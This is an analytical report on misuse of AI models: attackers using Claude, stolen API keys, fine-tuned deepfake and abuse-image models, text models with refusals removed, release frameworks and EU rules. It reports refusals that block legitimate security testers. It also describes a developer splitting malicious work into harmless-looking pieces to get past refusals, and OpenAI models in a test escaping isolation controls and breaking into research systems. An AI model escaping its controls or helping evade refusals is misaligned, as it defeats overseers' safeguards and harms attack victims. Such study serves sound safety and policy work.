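Other users turned to other companies' models. One platform served virologists in countries where Anthropic doesn't offer Claude, and its developers automatically used a competitor's more permissive model for requests that Claude would refuse. According to Anthropic, Z.AI researchers collecting training data on hacking gave up on Claude Fable and moved to Opus 4.6 and another American company's leading model, which they thought had weaker safeguards. In both cases people chose a model by which requests it would accept, and price doesn't seem to have been a factor.

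Price may matter less to criminals than to ordinary customers, because some criminals don't pay. One political hacker ran a campaign for a month on stolen API keys, the codes that let a program use a customer's account. Members of an extortion group switched to their victims' keys as soon as they found them. Someone using a stolen key pays no more for Opus than for the cheaper Haiku. The earlier arithmetic on cheap repeated attempts applies to attackers who pay for their own tokens.

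None of the cases in the table involved a fine-tuned copy of Claude.

### What the models added to attacks

For most of the hacking cases, Anthropic says only that the attackers used Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. It found no malicious hacking with Fable or Mythos and credits their safeguards for this, although few outsiders can use Mythos.

The attacks used familiar methods, such as phishing and stolen passwords, but one person could now do more work. A Russian espionage group had AI agents check whether security products detected its malware and rebuild the malware until it went undetected. The political hacker, working alone, broke into at least 14 of 42 target organisations. Security Boulevard's *Anthropic Report Shows Bad Actors Abusing Claude in Attacks* (2025) describes an earlier case in which a criminal used the coding tool Claude Code for nearly every stage of a series of extortion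 attacks and let Claude choose which data to steal.

Malicious hackers seem to use AI most often to make attack tools. Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026), a law firm's summary, covers 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious hacking activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Of these, 67.3% had used AI to write malware or other attack tools. That figure covers only accounts Anthropic caught and doesn't measure how many of the tools worked.

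Refusals stopped some of this work. Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests from the Iranian malware developer, but did worse when the developer split the work into harmless-looking pieces across several sessions. A small model might be no easier to fool this way than a large one, since each piece looks like ordinary web development.

### What the vulnerability figures show

Clubic reported in *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (2026) that the year's count of software flaws had passed 100,000 by mid-November. The security firm VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI. The share of flaws that attackers exploit stayed near 1.4%.

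If attackers keep exploiting 1.4% of flaws, the number they exploit will grow with the total, from about 700 of 50,000 flaws to about 1,400 of 100,000. The current share could also rise, since attackers have had little time to use the newest flaws.

These figures don't show that cheap models caused the increase in exploited flaws. Defenders also use AI to search for flaws, and each one they report adds to the total. Trusted users of Claude Mythos Preview alone found more than 10,000 flaws, using a model that was neither cheap nor public. Attackers can also exploit flaws without AI, even flaws found with AI. To attribute the increase to cheap models, researchers would need to know which model, if any, an attacker used for each flaw, and the totals don't include that information.

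A group of Chinese-speaking hackers, at least two of them undergraduates, had Claude search network equipment for flaws around the clock. Anthropic reports that one of their automated searches produced more than a dozen possible new flaws in a month. That is alarming for a small group, but it is a tiny part of the yearly total of new flaws.

### Fine-tuned image models

Harm from cheap fine-tuning is most clearly documented for image generators. The modified models are often public, as are many of the images they produce.

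In *Deepfakes on Demand*, Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt (2025) studied models for making deepfakes, which are realistic fake images of identifiable people. On Civitai, a site for sharing image models, they found 34,439 fine-tuned models whose makers had tagged them "celebrity". People had downloaded these models 14.9 million times by December 2024. Four-fifths were LoRA add-ons, which an ordinary user can train on a home computer. Some of the people depicted were not widely known, including one with fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers. The researchers also labelled 2,083 deepfake models by hand, and 96% depicted women.

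How many of the models were for sexual images is less clear. Makers tagged 14.5% of the celebrity models "sexy" and 0.2% "nude", but the site banned sexual pictures of real people, so makers had a reason to avoid such tags. Most fine-tuning of image models does not involve real people. In the study, 7.3% of 10,991 Stable Diffusion variants were for deepfakes, compared with 29% of variants of Flux, a newer model family.

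Fine-tuning can remove refusals from a text model, but here it adds a face that the original image model can't draw. The original model can't draw a private person who wasn't in its training data, and the LoRA adds that ability. Filtering the original training data is therefore little protection, because the missing data is only a small set of photographs, which many people have already put online themselves.

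#### What happened after a ban

Civitai banned models of real people in May 2025. *Video Deepfake Abuse* (2025) attributes the decision to new regulations and pressure from payment companies. Users then organised to save more than 5,000 of the banned models and re-upload them to Hugging Face. That is about one-seventh of the number counted the previous December.

Sharing on an anonymous message board also rose briefly two months after the ban. *It Takes a Forum* (2026) suggests users may have moved there from Civitai, though a single short spike is weak evidence. Another study of such a board, *From Celebrities to Anyone* (2026), found that nearly all the sexual image models people shared there came through one archive site. The original host had deleted 63.0% of the archive's models at least once, but people could still download them.

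Wang, Xu and Lin (2026), in *Monet*, looked at eight sites and counted 23,947 image models that their makers advertised for harmful uses. They counted each version and copy separately. About 41% of the models had copies on more than one site, and 12%, or about 2,900, were still available after their original site had banned them. The researchers defined "harmful" broadly, as anything that a major site prohibits or restricts. Three-quarters of the models were for sexual content, much of it not of real people, and more than a third infringed somebody's intellectual property.

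Only 935 of the models were for deepfakes of real people, compared with 34,439 on Civitai before its ban. The ban may explain some of the difference, but comparing the two counts can't show how large its effect was, because the later study searched for a short list of keywords and makers may have stopped labelling their models openly. Bans probably still deter casual users.

#### Images of child sexual abuse

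The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity that finds and removes images of child sexual abuse, assessed 8,029 realistic AI-generated images and videos in 2025. That was 14% more than the year before, according to the IWF's *‘Dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse reaches record high* (2026).

The total rose only modestly, but the Internet Watch Foundation's *Harm without limits* (2026) reports that the number of AI videos rose from 13 to 3,443. If the totals for both years cover the same kinds of material, still images fell from about 7,000 to about 4,600. Analysts put 65% of the AI videos in the worst legal category, compared with 43% of other criminal videos.

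AI images remain a small part of reported child sexual abuse imagery. The Independent's *Reports of AI-generated child sexual abuse imagery soar by 154%* (2026) puts the number of reports containing realistic AI material at 491 in 2025, up from 193. The Internet Watch Foundation's *AI becoming ‘child sexual abuse machine’* (2026) gives 312,030 confirmed reports of all kinds that year, so about 0.16% contained such material. One report can contain many images, and the numbers are still growing. Analysts found more AI images in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025, according to a headline in the foundation's *Hundreds of British under-18s reporting nude or sexual imagery of themselves*.

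Fine-tuning plays a direct part in this. In December 2025, the charity's analysts found 202 fine-tuned models on one hidden forum, including some that reproduced the likenesses of known victims. Strangers can use such models to make new abuse images of a survivor years after the abuse ended. Nobody has published how many of the 8,029 items came from fine-tuned models. Many of the images still require powerful hardware and months of practice, according to the Internet Watch Foundation's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material (CSAM)*.

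These offenders clearly prefer models they can download, because a company hosting a model might keep records and identify them. Some forums expel members who try to use a hosted service. Monitoring by providers does deter these offenders from using hosted services, but they use downloadable models instead.

Children are also reporting more faked images. CADE Project's *Reports of fake sexual images involving children rise in the UK* counts 420 reports in the first half of 2026 from British children who believed someone had faked a sexual image of them, compared with 397 in all of 2025. Not all of these fakes involved AI.

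### Text models without refusals

Removing a text model's refusals is cheap in the laboratory, and many people publish models they have modified this way. 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) found 3,471 such models that appeared on Hugging Face between January 2024 and early March 2026. Other users had compressed and republished them 8,164 times, mostly so they would run on home computers. Three accounts made 52% of those copies. Hugging Face no longer hosts one of the three, but copies of that account's models survive elsewhere.

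The number of new models released each month rose from about 89 to about 338 after November 2025, when a tool that automated the work appeared. But the number of applications using these models had started rising months earlier, as the models became easier to install and run. 10a Labs concludes that convenience affects use more than the number of models does.

One commercial service sells access to a text model without refusals, so customers don't need to run the model themselves. The service charges $0.20 per million input tokens, which is twice the price of GPT-6 Luna but low enough that it would deter few people. The same company sells access to mainstream models.

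About 41% of the models in the collection have 3 billion to 8 billion weights, and this small size limits what they know about dangerous subjects. The label on a model also isn't always accurate. 10a Labs cites a 2025 study by Sokhansanj in which models of this kind complied with 74.1% of unsafe requests and turned down about a quarter.

#### What people use them for

10a Labs found 1,643 public software projects that used or recommended a model without refusals, and classified 411 of them (25%) as openly malicious. The other 75% could serve both lawful and harmful purposes. Chatbots were the largest group, at 37%, followed by security tools and document processing at 16% each. Nine projects were dedicated malware generators.

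There are good reasons to want a model without refusals. A commercial model may refuse to help a penetration tester. A novelist may want a convincing murderer, and a court clerk may need summaries of violent evidence. Someone with confidential documents may want a model that runs offline and never refuses to process a page. 10a Labs points out that the developers of the ambiguous projects still deliberately chose a model without refusals, but that choice alone is little evidence of harm.

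The 25% figure is also uncertain because a language model sorted the projects and no one checked a sample to measure its error rate. A project's description is evidence of what its author intended, but many public projects have few users.

#### What downloads can measure

*Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025) counted 11,598 text models without refusals on Hugging Face, with an average of 15,461 downloads each. Multiplied together, that makes

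11,598 × 15,461 ≈ 179 million downloads

The average is misleading because only 7.91% of the models had more than 10,000 downloads. The tenth most popular had about 2.56 million, so the top ten together account for at least 25.6 million, or 14% of the total. Most of the other models attracted little interest.

For comparison, *The ATOM Report* (2026) counted more than 3 billion downloads of about 1,500 prominent open language models of all kinds between November 2023 and March 2026. Downloads of models without refusals are thus far from negligible, though the two studies cover different periods.

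Download counts are reasonable evidence that a model is easy to get and that people want it, but they don't measure how many people use it or how much harm it does. They can overstate use, because a program that fetches a model each time it starts can add thousands of downloads, and a curious person may download a model and never open it. They can also understate use, because one download can supply a service with thousands of customers, and copies that people share privately aren't counted. The number of models doesn't measure harm either, since many are near-copies of each other.

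### Misuse that nobody sees

A provider can study misuse on its own service because it has the account records and often the conversations. Nobody has equivalent records for models run on private computers, so known cases will overrepresent hosted models.

Suppose 100 offenders use a hosted model and another 100 use a downloaded one. The provider catches 30 of the first group, and police or researchers happen to learn about 2 of the second. Hosted models would then account for 30 of the 32 known cases, or 94%, although half of the offenders used downloaded ones. The numbers are invented, but any large difference in detection rates would skew the known cases in the same way.

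Providers also can't see all the misuse on their own services. Some of the virologists who evaded Anthropic's regional limits reached Claude through services that kept no record of the conversations. Providers mainly find the kinds of misuse their detection systems are designed to detect, and they can't follow a project once the work moves elsewhere. For example, a weapons team in Yemen used Claude to develop guidance software but had already built simulation tools that worked offline.

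In an operation in Mali, a developer used Claude to help build a system designed to monitor about 25 million SIM cards and write a report on any phone number without requiring a court order. Anthropic could see the operation only while the developer was using Claude. Anthropic banned the developer's account, which ended Claude's part in the engineering but had no effect on the finished system, because it runs on local models.

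Investigators can learn something about misuse on private machines from the fake images that offenders post. An analyst may recognise the victim and sometimes find traces of the model that made the image. But the Internet Watch Foundation says that much of the material is on offline devices and encrypted networks that it can't inspect. Text leaves fewer traces, because a phishing email or a piece of malware may look the same whether a person, a hosted model or a downloaded model wrote it. The small number of confirmed crimes involving text models that don't refuse harmful requests is therefore weak evidence that such crimes are rare.

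## How developers and regulators account for fine-tuning when releasing models

Leading AI companies publish frameworks that set out which tests and safeguards a model needs before release. A company that tests its model with the refusals removed assumes that somebody will remove them, so the frameworks are also evidence of how durable each company thinks its safeguards are. European law has a separate rule for people who modify somebody else's model, which measures the modification by the amount of computing used to make it.

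### What the company frameworks require

The table compares OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) and Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* (April 2026). OpenAI's is the oldest, and eWeek reported in August 2026 that OpenAI was preparing a new version (*OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*).

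| Company | Does it test without safeguards? | Smaller and derived models | What prompts a new assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Yes, with a version that almost never refuses. It also fine-tunes the model if it will release the weights | Usually need no extra safeguards if the original model was below High | Allowing fine-tuning or releasing weights, if the old assessment no longer fits. Unexpectedly large gains in ability |
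| Google DeepMind | Judges the risk before safeguards, but does not mention fine-tuning the model for the test | May check models below the frontier for gains in ability | Gains in ability large enough to undermine the earlier case for release |
| Anthropic | Policy does not specify | Reports cover every public model but may group similar ones | A report every three to six months, and an extra analysis for a significantly more capable model |
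| Meta | Usually, with a version that has no safety mitigations yet | Reports cover frontier models | Opening a model that was closed. Material gains in ability |

OpenAI's rule fits the experimental evidence best because it matches the test to the access people will have. OpenAI assumes that people who can download a model's weights will fine-tune it, so it ran a worst-case test on gpt-oss. Under the framework that Concordia AI wrote with Z.AI, the Chinese developer of GLM-5.3, a worst-case test is also necessary before an open release.

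Testing a model without its safeguards carries its own risk. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* describes an incident during internal hacking tests for which the company had reduced its models' safeguards. The models got past the controls meant to isolate them and broke into parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and Hugging Face's systems.

The frameworks are weaker on what customers do after release. Google DeepMind reassesses a model when its abilities grow, but fine-tuning that removes refusals adds almost no ability, so it would not prompt a reassessment. OpenAI counts the start of a fine-tuning service as a possible reason for a new assessment, but its framework doesn't require a separate one for each customer's fine-tuned copy. Anthropic discusses modified weights only in connection with theft and insiders. Its policy has no rule on fine-tuning by customers,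 although companies have been able to fine-tune Claude through Amazon.

There is a reasonable defence of this approach, but only for the extreme harms that the frameworks cover. If a company has already assessed the model without refusals, a customer's copy without refusals is no more dangerous than the version it assessed, as long as the output classifier and account checks still apply to the copy. But OpenAI defines severe harm as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A law firm's model that starts to help with fraud after fine-tuning, or a model that has become broadly misaligned and gives bad medical advice, is far below that level.

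When OpenAI published its framework, Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at the company, complained that it no longer required safety tests of fine-tuned models. He called this a quiet reduction in OpenAI's commitments (Fortune, 2025). The relevant footnote exempts models that OpenAI has fine-tuned, distilled or compressed from one it found to be below High, unless there is reason to expect a significant gain in ability. The exemption doesn't apply to versions of a model already rated High. It is sensible for a model far below the High threshold but riskier for one close to it, because fine-tuning on new material can add knowledge, and OpenAI might need a test to detect this.

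A full analysis of a cheap model can also take longer to appear. Anthropic publishes an extra analysis between reports only when a new public model is significantly more capable than every model it has already analysed. A new Haiku model will rarely meet that condition, so its analysis may not appear until the next report, up to six months later. Until then, Anthropic's system cards provide some of the missing analysis.

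Much depends on how strictly each company interprets its own rules. Google DeepMind says it "may" check its smaller models, and OpenAI decides for itself when an assessment is no longer "reasonably applicable". The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) concluded that such frameworks have "weak teeth" because they sometimes lack numerical thresholds, independent audits or clear decision-making authority. The institute campaigns for tighter control of AI, but the wording of the fine-tuning rules supports its criticism.

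### The EU rule on modified models

Under the EU's AI Act, the provider of a general-purpose model has legal duties, including documenting the model. Someone who fine-tunes another company's model could also become a provider, but the European Commission's *General FAQ* says this happens only in exceptional cases, when the modification uses more than a third of the computing that went into training the original model. Even then, the new provider's duties cover only the modification.

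Technology's Legal Edge (2025), a legal blog, describes the test as slightly more open. Regulators judge case by case whether a modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk, and going over one third creates a presumption that it does. The Commission's guidelines acknowledge that few current modifications would reach the threshold.

Fine-tuning to remove refusals doesn't come close. The computing needed to train a given model grows with the number of tokens, so the fraction is roughly

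fine-tuning tokens / original training tokens

A model trained on 3 trillion tokens would need to be fine-tuned on another 1 trillion to reach the one-third threshold. An attacker who used 1 million tokens, or about 3,000 examples of 325 tokens each, would reach one-millionth of that threshold. Many of the experiments on refusals used far fewer examples.

A person who modifies a model often doesn't know how much computing its developer used. Freshfields, a law firm, explains that the threshold is then a third of 10²⁵ operations for a model with systemic risk, and a third of 10²³ for other general-purpose models. Training takes about six operations per weight per token, so the same million tokens on a model with 70 billion weights would take

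6 × (7 × 10¹⁰) × 10⁶ ≈ 4.2 × 10¹⁷ operations

That is about one eight-millionth of the higher threshold and one eighty-thousandth of the lower one. Reaching the higher threshold would cost about $12 million if a chip rents for $5 an hour and does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second. Lermen and colleagues removed the refusals from a model of this size for less than $200.

The threshold is reasonable for its main purpose. The Commission wants to support innovation, and a firm that fine-tunes a model on its own contracts shouldn't have to do the same paperwork as a company that built one from scratch. Compute is also easy to estimate in advance. But it is a poor measure of whether a model is still safe, because modifications that use very little compute can do the most damage to refusals. Someone who removes a model's refusals and publishes it could have changed its systemic risk significantly,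 yet has little reason to expect a provider's duties under guidance that relies so heavily on the one-third compute threshold.

The one-third test also doesn't apply when the original developer fine-tunes its own model. Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025) explains that the result counts as the same model, however much computing power the developer uses. The developer's duties therefore continue through its own updates.

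American developers also have legal duties in the United States. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a separate governance framework explaining how its practices fit California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the EU's code of practice. The company said it still relies on its voluntary Preparedness Framework to manage its most serious risks, including in ways that go beyond what the law requires.

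### The case for open release

Supporters of open release argue that a developer should publish a model's weights unless somebody can show that release adds significant risk. They reason that if an attacker can already download an equally capable model, withholding another one doesn't protect anyone and deprives other people of its benefits.

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, argued in August 2026 that a handful of companies should not control powerful AI, and that American open models are needed to compete with Chinese ones (Fortune, 2026). Meta promised to publish the weights of Muse Spark 1.2, its most advanced model on the market, and released Muse Glimmer, an open model that can run on a personal computer. Chan and Ortutay noted in *Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk* (2026) that the essay appeared days after a Meta model had hacked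 another company.

If concentrated power is a danger, keeping weights secret is not necessarily the cautious choice. This is the strongest part of Zuckerberg's argument, because it means people who want restrictions bear some of the burden of proof. He also has a commercial interest in making the argument, since open models weaken rivals that sell access to closed ones.

The practical benefits of open models are easier to verify. Casper and colleagues note that the release of DeepSeek R1 let independent researchers do safety work on a near-frontier model. Almost all the experiments on hardening and filtering needed open weights, so much of what is known about fragile safeguards comes from open models. A clinic can run Muse Glimmer on its own computer without sending patient records to another company. A business that depends on an open model can change hosts or keep the model for as long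 as it likes, while OpenAI's fine-tuning customers will lose most of their models when the company retires the ones they were built on.

Cheap access to closed models has some of the same benefits. A volunteer who maintains free software can afford to have GPT-6 Luna read large amounts of code and bug reports. But the low price doesn't give the volunteer any privacy from OpenAI or any say in when Luna changes.

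### The case for withholding dangerous weights

Other developers would keep a model's weights secret once its abilities pass a certain level of danger. A developer that withholds weights by mistake can release them later, but it can't take back released weights or monitor how people use the copies.

Anthropic comes close to this position in its recommendations for the whole industry. For models that could significantly help people with basic technical training to make a biological or chemical weapon, it wants developers to show that neither ordinary use nor theft of the weights would make a catastrophe significantly more likely. Publishing the weights gives everyone what a thief would get. Although Anthropic doesn't say so, a developer could therefore meet this standard with an open release only if the model were safe without any removable safeguard. Google DeepMind likewise says that the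 weights of its most capable models need protecting because anyone who has them may be able to remove any safeguard. It still allows an open release if it judges that the benefits outweigh the risks.

Experiments on hardened models support the factual premise, since no published method has preserved refusals against determined fine-tuning while keeping the model useful. Critics of Zuckerberg's essay added evidence that models' abilities are already causing trouble. Anthony Aguirre, head of the Future of Life Institute, pointed to at least three occasions on which AI models had hacked other companies (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026).

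The main weakness of withholding model weights is that it works only if other developers do it too. Anthropic says it can't commit to following its industry-wide recommendations alone, because the developers with the weakest protections might then set the pace of AI development. Google DeepMind likewise expects its recommended security levels to do little good unless the whole field adopts them. If a rival publishes an equally capable model, a company that keeps its own weights secret delays public access to those capabilities by a few months at most.

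### The case for staged release

In a staged release, such as Z.AI's release of GLM-5.3, the developer uses those months to give vetted users the model first and publishes the weights last, if at all. Casper and colleagues recommend more research on staged releases because they let a developer see unexpected uses while it can still change its plans.

OpenAI makes the argument most fully for hacking. Its proposals on cyber defence describe a temporary "defender's window", in which people who protect computer systems can use new abilities before these become widely available to attackers. Its tests of GPT-5.6 give this some support. OpenAI found the model better at finding and fixing flaws than at exploiting them in real attacks, so broad access should help defenders more for now. OpenAI reserves the most sensitive abilities for trusted defenders and expects defenders' advantage to shrink as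 models get better at attacking.

Staged release works better against hacking than against biological threats. Installing a software fix removes the flaw, but a few months' notice does much less to prepare a country for a new virus. Staging also depends on good vetting. The final stage of an open release is as irreversible as releasing everything on the first day, so the developer has to be willing to stop if the early stages reveal a serious danger.

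### Where the positions part

Much of the disagreement is about the baseline for measuring marginal risk, the risk that a model adds. For its High rating in biology, OpenAI compares the help a model gives with what tools available in 2021 could provide. Google DeepMind measures added harm against a world without generative AI, and Anthropic's test for new biological weapons compares a model with the best AI models of 2023. The companies use these fixed baselines to judge how dangerous a model is, but all three can also consider what rival models already offer when deciding how to respond to the danger.

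The choice matters because small increases accumulate. Suppose every new release adds 5% to the risk of an attack, and each developer may release anything that adds less than 10%. All of them pass, but after ten releases the risk is

1.05¹⁰ ≈ 1.63

or 63% above where it began. A fixed baseline would reveal the increase. It would also stop the eleventh developer from releasing a model that changes almost nothing, which seems unfair to that developer and achieves little if the other ten models remain available.

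OpenAI and Anthropic try to limit their reliance on comparisons with rivals. If another developer releases a High model with weaker safeguards, OpenAI may relax its own, but only if it says so publicly, finds no meaningful increase in overall risk and stays more protective than the rival. The last condition is hard to guarantee for an open-weight model. Anthropic must still report the absolute level of risk, and its board and an independent trust must approve any report that relies heavily on such a comparison.

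The value of delay depends on how likely a release is to prove dangerous. Let *p* be that probability, *L* the net loss if the developer publishes a dangerous model, *b* the monthly benefit of a safe one and *m* the number of months of delay. If waiting would reveal the danger, it is worthwhile when

pL > (1 − p)bm

If a model has a 1% chance of being dangerous, a three-month delay is justified only if the loss would exceed 297 months of benefits, or about 25 years' worth. If the chance is 10%, the loss need only exceed 27 months' worth. People who disagree only about the chance of danger can therefore reach opposite conclusions. The case for waiting also weakens if another developer is about to publish an equivalent model, because much of the loss would happen anyway.

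Finally, refusals can block honest users. OpenAI says its hacking safeguards for GPT-5.6 Sol block roughly ten times as much potentially harmful activity as those of earlier models. It acknowledges that they also get in the way of legitimate users, such as security testers, who can retry a blocked request on a less capable model but get a worse answer. Vetted access solves this problem for testers who qualify, but not for freelancers, small firms and people in countries the company doesn't serve. With open weights, testers can remove the refusals, but so can attackers, and the harm then falls on the attackers' victims instead of on honest users.
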